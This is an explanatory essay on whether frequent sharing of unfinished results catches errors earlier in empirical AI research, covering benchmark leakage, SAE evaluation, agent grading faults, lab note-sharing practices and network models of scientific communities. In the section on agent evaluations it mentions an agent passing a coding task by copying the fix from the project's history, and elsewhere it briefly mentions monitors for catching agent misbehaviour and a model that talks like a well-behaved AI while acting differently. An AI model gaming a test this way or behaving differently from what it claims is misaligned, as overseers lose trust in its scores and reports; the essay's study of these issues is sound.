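# Frequent sharing of half-finished results and error-catching in empirical AI research

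## What half-finished results are and which errors sharing might catch

Empirical AI researchers train a model or take an existing one, change something about it, measure the effect and write up the result, usually for a conference. Weeks or months pass between the first run and the paper, and until then the work consists of plots, tables and messages. A half-finished result is a plot, number or observation that a researcher shares before she would defend it in a paper. Many groups share such results every week. Some also have a colleague repeat an experiment before release, or post early findings so that other laboratories can test them.

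These habits have several purposes, including deciding what to try next. The question here is whether sharing catches errors sooner than review of the finished paper does. Review misses some errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker over 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor.

### One experiment, from idea to paper

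In this invented example, Ines works in a group of four. She wants to test whether a language model gets better at mathematics if training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer, which would remove the need for an answer key. She starts with a base model, a general model that a company has released for others to build on. Her test set is a public benchmark of 500 competition problems, and she scores the model on it before and after training. The comparison works only if the model has never seen these problems, because it may recite the answer to a problem it has seen.

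Ines writes the code in a week. Her training problems come from several websites, one of which carries 140 of the 500 test problems. She has written a filter to remove test problems, but it compares text character by character, and the site uses different spacing in its formulas. The filter removes nothing and prints no warning. This is a bug, meaning a mistake in code, data or configuration that makes an experiment differ from the one its author believes she ran.

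Training takes four days and produces twenty copies of the model, saved at different points. Ines scores all twenty on the test set and plots the best one, which gets 71%, compared with 58% for the base model. She has computed each score correctly, but she makes an analysis error by using the same problems to choose the best copy and to report how good it is. Some of the 13-point gain comes from the leak and some from luck in picking the best of twenty. Some may also come from her method, but the plot doesn't show how much each contributed.

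The caption under the plot describes a gain on one benchmark, but when she drafts the abstract, she writes that "language models can teach themselves to reason". That is an overclaim, a conclusion stronger or broader than the results support. Even if she repaired the filter, chose the saved copy properly and five points of the gain remained, the claim would still be too broad, because she has tried only one model on one set of problems.

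Similar errors occur in real projects. An appendix to *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on checking models' written reasoning, lists every error its team found that could have affected a reported number. One input to the team's detector came from the reference solutions and raised the detector's AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing) from 0.717 to 0.791. The data split could also put a question's first attempt in the training set and its retry in the test set, and an early version chose a weighting by maximising the test score, much as Ines chose her saved copy.

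Leakage can inflate a score substantially or hardly at all, so a colleague's warning that "you might have leakage" gives little idea of how large the error is. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. By contrast, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports nine experiments on preprocessing mistakes, such as normalising the data before splitting it, and none inflated the score by as much as 0.005 on a similar zero-to-one scale.

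Ines could also have inherited the leak without writing any faulty code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models by letting them keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, along with reference solutions that were not in its input. When leaked items earned no credit, its average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four to last.

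In *Perspectives on scientific error*, Van Ravenzwaaij, Bakker and colleagues (2023) also follow one researcher through a project, an invented social scientist named Riley, and mark where each error enters her study. They separate mistakes, which are slips in the work itself, from bias, which comes from outside pressures such as careers and funding. The broken filter is a mistake, while the inflated abstract is probably due in part to bias. A colleague whose name will be on the same paper has a strong reason to find the filter bug but less reason to object to the abstract. Early testing can also miss mistakes. Riley's assistant tries out the study on two members of the laboratory, and nobody notices that the program is failing to record some of the answers.

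### Where the checks fall

Informal sharing means showing half-finished results in meetings, chat channels, notes or short posts, without formal review. In internal replication, a second person or team in the same group or project repeats a result before publication. In a cross-lab check, people from another organisation rerun, test or discuss the result.

| Check | Point in Ines's project | What the checker has to look at |
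|---|---|---|
| Informal sharing | Every week from the first | A plot or message, and Ines's answers to questions |
| Internal replication | Weeks 8 to 10, before release | Her code and data, or a description from which to write new code |
| Cross-lab check | Usually from the first public post, in week 10 | Whatever her group releases |
| Peer review | Months 4 to 7 | The finished paper, sometimes with code |
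| Correction after publication | Month 8 onward | The paper, the code, and what others have built on them |

Research fields use the word "replication" in several ways. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, an information retrieval conference, uses "repeatability" for the same team with the same setup, "replicability" for a different team with the same setup, and "reproducibility" for a different team with a different setup. Internal replication falls between the first two, and the errors it can find depend on how close it is to the second. If Ines's colleague reruns her script, the filter fails in the same way and he gets 71% again, but if he writes his own filter from her description, he has a fair chance of noticing the 140 problems.

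Meetings are better for catching other errors. Someone who sees a 13-point jump may ask which saved copy it comes from, and the answer would reveal the analysis error within a minute. People at the same meeting will probably miss the leak unless one of them knows the website. The overclaim is hardest for her own group to test, because that takes other models and benchmarks, which another laboratory is more likely to have running already.

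Peer reviewers see a project late and see less of it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, who argue in *Position* (2025) that conferences should open a track for refutations, point out that reviewers have several weeks at most. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions that year. Reviewers could not detect the filter from the text of Ines's paper. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan gathered surveys of errors that affected 329 papers in 17 fields, with data leakage in every field. They called that total a lower bound, partly because most of the surveys were based on reading the papers without checking the code.

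There are even fewer checks after publication. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way for others to attach a correction to it. Outside replication is gaining some standing. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* makes a long-running reproducibility challenge an official track of the December 2026 conference. But a reproducibility paper must first pass review at a journal, so it appears many months after the original.

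### Why the date of discovery matters

If a colleague spots the broken filter in week 2, Ines changes a line and repeats four days of training. If nobody notices it until week 12, she will have run three follow-up experiments on the same data, and someone else in the group will have copied the filter into another project. After a year, other laboratories will have compared their methods with her 71% result.

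Later work can quickly come to depend on an unnoticed defect. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can reproduce machine learning papers, describes a run in which two incompatible software versions corrupted a conversion script's output without any warning. The agent noticed only after training a model on that data, and it spent the rest of its budget on the defect.

The best-known real counterpart of Ines's leak concerns Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard benchmark, and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a newer benchmark, it reproduced none. By then, about ten other papers had used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by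 rewarding its outputs, to improve Qwen2.5 at mathematics. Some of them used little correct feedback, and one used random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement on freshly generated arithmetic problems, and they concluded that the leak explained the odd results.

That conclusion is in dispute. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept that the leak may be real but deny that it caused the gains. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor the Llama model could complete the puzzles in one test set from a fragment, yet training with random rewards still raised Qwen's score on them from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Wu, Wang and colleagues think such training works wherever a model is already good at the task. The two teams used different clean tests, and this evidence does not settle the disagreement. Still, it seems safe to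 say that a test needing little compute and no training would have shown every one of those projects that its benchmark was suspect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 warning about earlier Qwen versions, so the information was available but had not spread widely enough.

Official correction does not stop later work from relying on an error either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) randomly sampled 400 papers from across the sciences that had been retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 of them in a citation database. Later work cited 53% of these a year or more after their retraction.

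*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) examined 171 software projects and found no evidence for software engineers' long-held belief that defects get much harder to fix the later they are found. Ines's filter is consistent with that finding, since the repair takes one line whether she makes it in week 2 or a year later. Early discovery helps by reducing the number of experiments and public claims that somebody must revisit, which the study did not measure. If nobody builds on a result, it hardly matters when the error is found.

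### Interpretability, sparse autoencoders and evaluations

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A researcher might record the model's internal activity while it reads, find a pattern that appears with French text, suppress that pattern and check whether the model's French gets worse. Ines has an answer key for her 500 problems, but an interpretability researcher usually has none, because nobody knows what the right explanation would look like. A persuasive but wrong explanation can therefore be mistaken for a discovery.

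Much of this work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that represent a model's internal activity as a few active features that people can, with luck, understand. The activity at one moment is a long list of numbers, x. The SAE approximates it as a sum, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction representing one feature, each z is the strength of that feature, and nearly all the z's are zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features at once. Researchers hope the directions match features the model really uses. But the true features of a language model are unknown, as Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, so researchers compare SAEs by indirect scores and then build on whichever design scores best. When Chanin trained four similar designs from three random starting points each, the best design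 according to several of the standard scores was different every time.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four SAE designs on artificial activity so that they would know the true features. They generated the activity from 3,200 features of their own choosing, some far more common than others. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, which would look like a good result, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth 43%. On real models, SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on a measure of how understandable the features are (0.87 against 0.90). These results don't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing, but they do mean that a good score shown in a weekly meeting gives a colleague little basis for judging whether an SAE has worked.

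An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Many evaluations now test agents, which work through a task over many steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides such a test into the tasks with their solutions, the model, the scaffold (the tools, prompts and loops around the model), and the software that runs and grades everything. A fault in any of these can change the score. For example, an agent may pass a coding task by copying the fix from the project's history, or fail because a tool was missing, and the results table will show only an ordinary pass or fail.

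*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a grading error on HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. On airline customer-service tasks, a general-purpose scaffold trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose scaffold often closed its conversations without triggering that ending. As a result, the grader scored only 51% of its attempts, against 98% for the specialised scaffold, and the software recorded the rest as failures. Grading the missing attempts raised the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed the gap, though most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database alone. Nothing had crashed and 0.30 is a believable score, so Liu found the error only by recomputing results from the underlying records. This suggests that groups hoping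 to catch such errors need to share their logs as well as their plots.

### What good evidence would need

To show that sharing catches errors earlier, a study would need a comparison group, a known set of errors, and the date someone found each one. It would also need to count false alarms and measure the time spent.

A laboratory that shares results every week and finds many bugs may be careful, or it may write a lot of bugs. Comparing its projects with similar ones that did not share would help to tell which, ideally with the projects that share chosen at random.

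A known set of errors gives the total needed to judge how well a checker does. If Ines's group finds five errors in a year, that is excellent if there were six and poor if there were fifty. Real errors that nobody found leave no record, so researchers sometimes use planted errors, which they put into a paper, program or dataset on purpose. The detection rate is the share of these that a checker finds. Bianchi and colleagues tested their AI checker this way by planting 90 errors in copies of five papers. Laboratory error logs are closer to daily work, but they don't show the total number of errors. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* describes an anonymous log at a biomedical institute where the same error seldom came back. This is encouraging, but the log doesn't include errors that no one reported.

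Accounts of errors rarely include dates. *Detection Is Not Enough* has a frank list that gives the size of many errors, but it would be more useful if it also gave the week each error entered and the week somebody noticed it. Liu gives dates for what happened after the errors were found. He reported three errors to HAL on 3 September 2026, and by 7 October the maintainers had confirmed all three and added notes to the site, but left the archived scores unchanged.

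False alarms matter as well as detection rate, because a colleague who objects to every plot will catch every error. Bianchi and colleagues had people examine 316 of the errors their checker flagged in published papers, and 53 were false alarms. In a research group, each objection takes someone an afternoon to check, and a mistaken one may lead the group to abandon a good idea. The meetings also take hours from everyone present, including people whose experiments had no errors.

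## How AI research groups share unfinished work

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, supervises many projects by people new to research. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he asks each project to keep its own channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. After each full day of work, everyone posts what they did, how it went, what they plan to do next, and anything that is slowing or worrying them. Senior people can post less often. He wants every message to give the full context of the experiment, because a result often makes no sense if one or two details are missing, and he may not read the clarification until 12 hours later.

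### Meetings, logs and code review

The group meets once a week, and the people running the experiments show slides of plots and tables. Perez thinks seeing concrete results lets supervisors notice things that the presenter missed and that would be lost in a spoken summary. He also wants a one-to-one meeting every four weeks, even if there is nothing to discuss, because some problems never come up in front of the group.

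But the weekly meeting covers only part of the work. Perez takes it as a good sign when there are too many new results to cover in an hour and the presenter has to pick the ones that matter most for the next decision. He usually leaves the agenda to the presenters, who know the experiments best. Letting them choose is sensible for planning, but it makes the meeting less likely to catch errors. Ines, for example, would naturally show her best saved copy and leave out the other nineteen.

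Most of Perez's reasons for frequent updates concern speed. When he judges a collaborator, he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 5% to communicating clearly. He reads the daily posts mainly to see whether someone is stuck or could be spending their time better.

*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025) describes a shared log of results, kept as a table with a row for each experiment that gives its name, the people involved, its status and the date of the last update. Each row opens a page where the team adds figures and thoughts. The page can be messy as long as close collaborators can follow it. Hughes and Perez also advise saving the scripts for each experiment in a dated folder, so that a colleague can find the settings and rerun it without asking.

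Hughes and Perez distinguish two ways of working. In "de-risk mode", a researcher tries to find out quickly whether an idea is worth pursuing. She usually works in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its output. Notebooks let her run sections of code in any order, and this is a common source of bugs. Colleagues discuss her goals and next steps but don't review her code thoroughly. In "extended project mode", the team moves the code into structured scripts, writes tests and reviews changes. Hughes and Perez report that they found many bugs in their projects once they insisted on reviewing core code, and that moving code out of notebooks often exposes bugs too.

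Hughes and Perez offer first-hand evidence that colleagues catch errors before publication, although they don't give a count. But the colleagues caught these bugs by reading code, which people looking at a plot in a chat channel don't do. Perez does about 75% of his work in de-risk mode, and even in extended mode, team members often approve their own notebooks and experiment scripts.

Code review may be even rarer in interpretability. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, passed Hughes and Perez's advice on to the people he mentors, but commented under their post that not all of it applies to his field. Experiments there often take minutes or even seconds, and almost an entire project may stay in de-risk mode. If so, an interpretability result could easily appear in a paper when only its author has read the code.

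AI assistants that write code create another difficulty, because a presenter may not know what her own program does. *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication*, from a research group at Columbia University, requires members to know their code and experiments well enough to answer a labmate's first reasonable follow-up question without checking with an AI assistant. The rule applies to lab meetings, Slack updates and weekly one-to-ones. It seems good for catching errors, since a colleague's question about a plot is of little use if the presenter can't answer it.

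### Public notes

When Anthropic's interpretability team began posting unfinished work publicly, it modeled the posts on lab meetings. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, the team asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Some of the notes covered early work that the team expected to publish, and others were small points that would probably never become a paper.

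The notes state the limits of their results. One, on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, reports that several experiments on real models had given "interesting, but inconclusive results". Another proposes finding the right number of features by looking for the description of a network's activity that takes the least information to write down. The method worked on artificial data where the team knew the answer, and the team presents the result as something still to be found in real models.

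The same issue lists recent comments on the team's papers, some from people who had reviewed drafts before publication. In one comment, which Anthropic published after the team's main paper on superposition, team members qualify a result from that paper. The paper had reported that features in small models formed regular geometric shapes, which the team considered perhaps its most surprising finding. Further work showed that the shapes depended more than expected on how many features competed for space and on how long the model trained.

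Three years later, the request to readers was worded the same. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 contains a single project, by members of its fellowship programme, with a link to a full paper. They averaged a model's internal activity over a whole turn of conversation before training an SAE on it, which leaves far fewer features to read. The summary reports that the new features did worse on one test, in which a judge model used features to pick the right turn out of ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with the new features, compared with 95% with ordinary ones. Readers who doubt a claim can check the paper, an option they did not have for the inconclusive experiments of 2023.

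Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted the format in April 2024 and credited Anthropic with the idea. The team included work that didn't yet meet its bar for a paper, along with replications and negative results. It tried to state its confidence in each result and warned readers that it expected to be wrong about at least some of them.

Labs can check each other's work quickly when both post early, as one of the replications shows. Anthropic suggested several changes to SAE training in its February 2024 update. By April, Google DeepMind had tried some of them and adopted one, a setting that sometimes helped and otherwise made no difference. It had also tested "ghost grads", a technique from Anthropic's January update, and found that it did worse than the existing method. A second lab had therefore reported on these ideas within about three months, when a conference would probably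 still have been reviewing them. However, a change that helps on one group's models may not help on another's, so a lab's decision not to adopt a suggestion doesn't mean it found an error.

After publishing a second report in 2025, on poor results with SAEs on practical tasks, the team began a new series of informal updates. The fifth post, Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), describes training Gemini 3 Flash on artificial documents and conversations in which the model has certain values. For many weeks, the team got nothing useful from the document stage. The team lists the choices that seemed to make it work, but says it did not test most of them separately.

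The post also describes an error in the training data. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, so it generated examples of the model doing so. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example looked reasonable, and the fault was visible only across the whole set. A colleague who saw three or four examples in a meeting would probably have approved them. Google DeepMind responded by building a program that searches a dataset for patterns that occur too often.

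In a comment on the post, a reader raised the more basic doubt that a model might learn to talk like a well-behaved AI while acting quite differently, and hoped someone could design an experiment to test this. The reader was questioning what the results mean rather than identifying a bug, which is how an outsider might catch an overclaim.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, describes its *Notes* as rough or unpolished updates and speculation, and keeps them separate from its main research. The page lists 20 notes from August 2025 to November 2026. The earliest replicates a Google DeepMind paper on catching misbehaviour by monitoring a model's written reasoning, and extends the finding to other companies' models. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa used Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI to argue that, under standard economic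 assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of individual researchers there. Kwa also wrote a note correcting misreadings of METR's work on time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability.

A note from September 2026 has the most useful format of the twenty. It lists the claims that would have to hold for a monitor to block dangerous actions by AI agents, the evidence for each claim, and the remaining gaps, so an outsider can go directly to the weakest claim. Other groups could copy this format, which would help readers more than a general warning that the work is preliminary.

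### Reasons for publishing early, and objections

OpenAI comes closest to naming error-catching as a purpose of sharing unfinished work. In December 2025 it opened an alignment research blog, which its post *Hello World* describes as "a lab notebook" for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. OpenAI wants to publish promising ideas early and get feedback because it considers open discussion a critical step in testing scientific work. It also promises that the posts will be "rigorous research contributions", which is a higher standard than Anthropic or Google DeepMind sets for its notes and is hard to reconcile with a lab notebook.

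Naomi Bashkansky, a member of OpenAI's alignment team, gave a more practical reason in *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* (2025). When she joined, she found more safety research than she had expected, but much of it was too short or informal for the company's main blog and had no other outlet. Anthropic and Google DeepMind give a similar reason for their notes. This is a good reason to publish, especially for negative results that might otherwise stay private, but it has little to do with finding errors.

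A reader's comment led to one quick correction at OpenAI, though not to a research result. The reader objected that the opening post presented AI that can improve itself as something the company would build, without acknowledging that it might be impossible to build safely. An OpenAI researcher agreed that the post should have addressed this, and the company added an earlier statement on the subject as a footnote.

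In the same discussion, someone suggested that Google DeepMind might want a blog like OpenAI's. A Google DeepMind researcher disagreed. The researcher thought a separate website mainly adds company branding to a post, which helps the company's reputation and may bring the work more readers. The researcher considered the extra reach a disadvantage for informal research because it is a "symmetric weapon", meaning that it helps weak results as much as strong ones. Google DeepMind mostly posts such work on public forums instead. The person who suggested the blog withdrew the suggestion.

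The objection seems right about reach, but moving to a forum solves only part of the problem. A forum post that opens by naming Google DeepMind's interpretability team still has the company's reputation behind it. Disclaimers don't solve it either, because someone who shares a single plot usually leaves out the disclaimer. If another laboratory then builds on a wrong result, publishing early has spread the error sooner. A laboratory could help by reporting how many of its early notes turned out to be wrong, so readers would know how far to trust the next one.

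### Marin

Marin, a project that began at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, builds language models in public. It records its experiments as issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, where other people can comment, and documents its code, data and mistakes while the work is going on. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, describe the aim as opening the whole scientific process behind a model. For readers who want only the outcome, many entries in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* have a one-line conclusion, such as which tokenizer worked best.

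The Marin team is small, so outside readers could matter more here than at a large company. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2025, when most of the students were away and there were few colleagues to show a plot to. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher kept the run going while working mostly on other projects.

Outsiders responded when the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, kept jumping and recovering for about 70,000 training steps. Marin reports in its retrospective that some people said the run was doomed, some were less sure, and others thought the curve looked acceptable. After a tip from Luca Soldaini, the team made the program skip abnormally large updates. This and similar measures reduced the spikes but didn't remove them, and at 80,000 steps the spikes became unmanageable. After two more fixes failed, the team added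 QK-Norm, which rescales some of the numbers inside the model's attention mechanism, and the spikes disappeared.

Before the run began, other laboratories had already reported that QK-Norm helps with this problem. The team considered using it at the start but decided against it, out of what it calls hubris, because two other models had trained well without it. Months of public discussion don't seem to have led the team to act on those reports sooner.

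The team found two more faults near the end, when it lowered the learning rate and mixed in better data. The first was a leak much like Ines's. A collection of mathematics data included test problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. The team had changed its code to drop the file, but an older copy was still stored on its machines. The leak seems to have lowered the model's score. The model did about 22 points worse on GSM8K than the weakest model in the comparison, but much better when the team worded the test differently. The standard version of the test puts special tags around each calculation, and the leaked copies had no tags. The Marin team believes the model had learned the untagged form so strongly that the tags hurt its performance.

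The team investigated because the score looked too low. If the leaked copies had matched the test's format, the score would probably have gone up, and nobody would have had the same reason to look. An outsider could have raised the question earlier, because Marin's retrospective on its previous model, which has 8 billion parameters, lists GSM8K in the same collection, and the team published that retrospective while the larger model was still in training. But GSM8K also has a legitimate training set, so the name alone would not have alarmed many readers.

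The second fault was in the order of the training data. To shuffle N blocks of text efficiently, the program sent block number x to position (a·x + b) mod N, where a and N have no common factor. This uses every block exactly once. But if a is very small or very large and neighbouring blocks are similar, the model trains on long stretches of related text. Near step 190,000 the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test data did not change. The team had already begun to suspect the shuffle, and this strengthened their suspicion.

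The group replaced the shuffle, changed the mathematics data and repeated the last 32,000 training steps. The discarded steps had used 1.07 trillion tokens (word fragments), about a sixth as many as went into the final model. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, although some of that gain may come from the new data rather than from removing the leak.

The Marin team says it noticed odd scores and curves in its own logs, and it doesn't credit an outside reader with finding either fault. The earlier retrospective also mentions no outside help in finding two mistakes: averaging the model's weights in the wrong direction for a while, and using settings from an older model for the first 2.7 trillion tokens. Outsiders may have done more than these accounts record, since the team thanks six named advisers on the loss spikes, its online community, and many people who wrote privately. Still,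 the published record of Marin is better evidence for keeping detailed logs than for sharing them with outsiders.

In the spring of 2026, before training a model with 129 billion parameters, Marin publicly predicted a final loss of 2.252. The run finished slightly better, as Percy Liang of Stanford reported in a message about the prediction and result, reposted in Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). Because the forecast was already public, the team could not adjust it to fit the result. This guards against exaggerating how well the team can predict a run, but it would do little to reveal a leaked test set.

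## Models of when early sharing helps a group reach the truth

Many people could read Marin's logs, but the team credits none of them with finding the leaked test problems. More readers do find more errors in some circumstances, and simple arithmetic shows how many more they can find and when adding readers stops helping.

### Several readers and repeated checks

Suppose Ines shows her plot to five colleagues, and each has a 0.3 chance of catching a particular error. If they succeed or fail independently, all five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so at least one catches it about 83% of the time. In general, if n readers each independently catch an error with probability p, at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The 0.3 is illustrative, but experiments with planted errors have measured real rates.

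Now suppose that half of all errors are invisible to everyone in the group, perhaps because a plot doesn't show the code that filtered the data, and that each reader catches 60% of the rest. One reader still finds 30% of errors on average. Five readers find 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or 49%, and adding more readers like them can't raise the total above 50%. A sixth similar reader would add only 0.3 percentage points, while one who catches 30% of the errors the others can't see would add 15. Ines would therefore gain more from one person who knows where her training problems came from than from several more people who read plots well.

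A single reader's detection rate is 30% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether a group has this problem. The group would need to check whether its members miss the same errors.

The same arithmetic applies to time. With one independent 30% check a week, the mean wait until someone catches the error is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 weeks. Five checks in the first five weeks and five readers of a finished paper in week 10 have the same 83% chance of catching it. But when the weekly checks succeed, they catch it in week 2.3 on average, before Ines has built much on the mistake. This is probably the simplest argument for sharing early. It applies only to errors that already exist, so if Ines first writes an overclaim in week 9, nobody can catch it in week 2.

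Blind spots affect the time it takes to find errors even more than the number found. If half the errors are invisible to the group, it never finds those, and it finds each of the others after 1.7 weekly checks on average. A laboratory that averages the delay over only the errors it found would therefore look very quick.

Weekly meetings break the assumption of independence because the same people often look at nearly the same plot. A colleague who missed the leak in week 1 because he had never heard of the website will not have a new 30% chance of catching it in week 2. A new reader, a sample of the training data or a different test set would make the next check more independent. Extra readers also raise more false alarms. If each reader wrongly objects to a sound result 10% of the time, at least one of five independent readers will do so 41% of the time.

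Readers can also lose their independence by listening to each other. Kevin Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), illustrates this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns privately drawing three marbles and announcing which colour they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blues and a red, but the three people before her have all said red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, so the two draws together contain either three of each colour or four reds and two blues. The other two announcements are further evidence for red, so the fourth person says red. Everyone after her reasons similarly, so the group never learns what the later people drew.

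Something similar could happen in a laboratory meeting if two senior people call a plot convincing and a student then reasonably decides that her doubt is mistaken. Asking everyone to write down doubts before anyone speaks would help. Wanting to fit in can also make things worse. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models scientists who prefer, other things being equal, to do what their neighbours do, and finds that this preference generally makes it harder for a community to reach an accurate consensus. The 2023 version corrects an error that a reader, Keith Dyck, noticed.

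### Zollman's model

In these calculations, the evidence already exists and someone only has to notice it. But researchers also use early results to decide what to test next, and a misleading result can stop them from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers. They know how well an old treatment works but are unsure whether a new one is better. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two, C and D, try it.

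The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D both get disappointing results. Such a result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. After all four researchers hear both results, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now thinks it is the better choice, so nobody tries it again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

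In Zollman's example, if D had seen only her own result, she would still have given the new treatment a probability of 0.56 and run another experiment. She stopped because she also heard about C's bad luck.

The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process in larger groups:

1. The old method succeeds with probability 0.5, and everyone knows it. The new method succeeds with probability 0.5 + δ, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 0.5 + δ or 0.5 − δ.
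2. Each scientist starts with a random probability that the new method is better. She uses the new method if this is above 0.5 and the old one otherwise.
3. In each round she runs n trials of her chosen method. Trials of the old method tell her nothing about the new one.
4. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours in the network, and updates her probability by Bayes's rule. If a batch of n trials of the new method has s successes, it multiplies her odds by r^(2s − n), where r = (0.5 + δ)/(0.5 − δ).
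5. The rounds continue until everyone has chosen the old method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Zollman set δ to 0.001 and n to 1,000, which makes the problem very hard. The better method succeeds 501 times in 1,000 on average, but chance commonly moves the count by 15 or more. In about 46% of batches, the better method succeeds fewer than 500 times, and an honest report of such a batch lowers everyone's confidence in the method.

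He compared a ring, in which each scientist sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone sees everything. He also tried a wheel, which is a ring with one member connected to everybody. Across 10,000 runs of each, the ring settled on the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the ring.

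Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six scientists and found the same trade-off. In groups of six, success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand.

In a complete network, everyone sees an unlucky batch of results at once and may give up on the new method together. In a ring, only three people see it, so someone further round may keep testing the method until better results arrive. Zollman compared the complete network of six scientists with the most reliable network of that size. After disappointing results, about four times as many scientists changed method in the complete network. When only one scientist was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. Good results also spread slowly in a sparse network,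 which is why the group takes so long to settle.

The only lasting mistake a group can make in Zollman's model is to abandon a new method that is better. If the new method is worse, the group always finds out, because anyone who believes in it keeps testing it, and more connections bring the answer sooner. Most of the errors in Ines's project make a new method look too good, and the model gives no reason to share less when a method is overrated. The risk of sharing more, in this model, is that a group will drop a good idea after one poor plot in a weekly meeting.

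### The conditions for the effect

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), reran the model with other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and zero when it succeeded 52.5% of the time or more. This fits how often chance makes the new method look worse than it is. At a 51% success rate, it succeeds in fewer than half of its trials in about a quarter of batches of 1,000, compared with only about 5% of batches at 52.5%.

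Group size matters too. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original δ, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977, which would be about 38 years if each round lasted a week.

Zollman wrote that the order of the three networks stays the same at any setting. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner never saw the order reverse, but they found no detectable difference between the networks over most of the range they tried. Their 2016 preprint called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase missing from the published abstract. The published paper concludes more mildly that the effect might occur in real communities, but that the models are so simplified that nobody knows which communities they describe.

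They found that the ring's advantage grew when scientists ran fewer trials in each round, because they updated more often and saw more short, misleading runs of results. This bears directly on sharing half-finished work, and empirical AI research can easily come close to these conditions. A small group may compare two training methods whose scores differ by half a point, run each once or twice, and choose between them at the next meeting. The Zollman effect deserves some weight there, even if it is negligible across a large field with plenty of data.

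Withholding the results still seems a poor remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that withholding leaves people with less data exactly when good data are scarce. They would rather have scientists keep exploring both options, or have the group set a rule for how much evidence it needs before it settles a question. Ines's group could easily adopt such a rule by sharing every run but agreeing not to drop a method until it has failed from, say, five random starting points.

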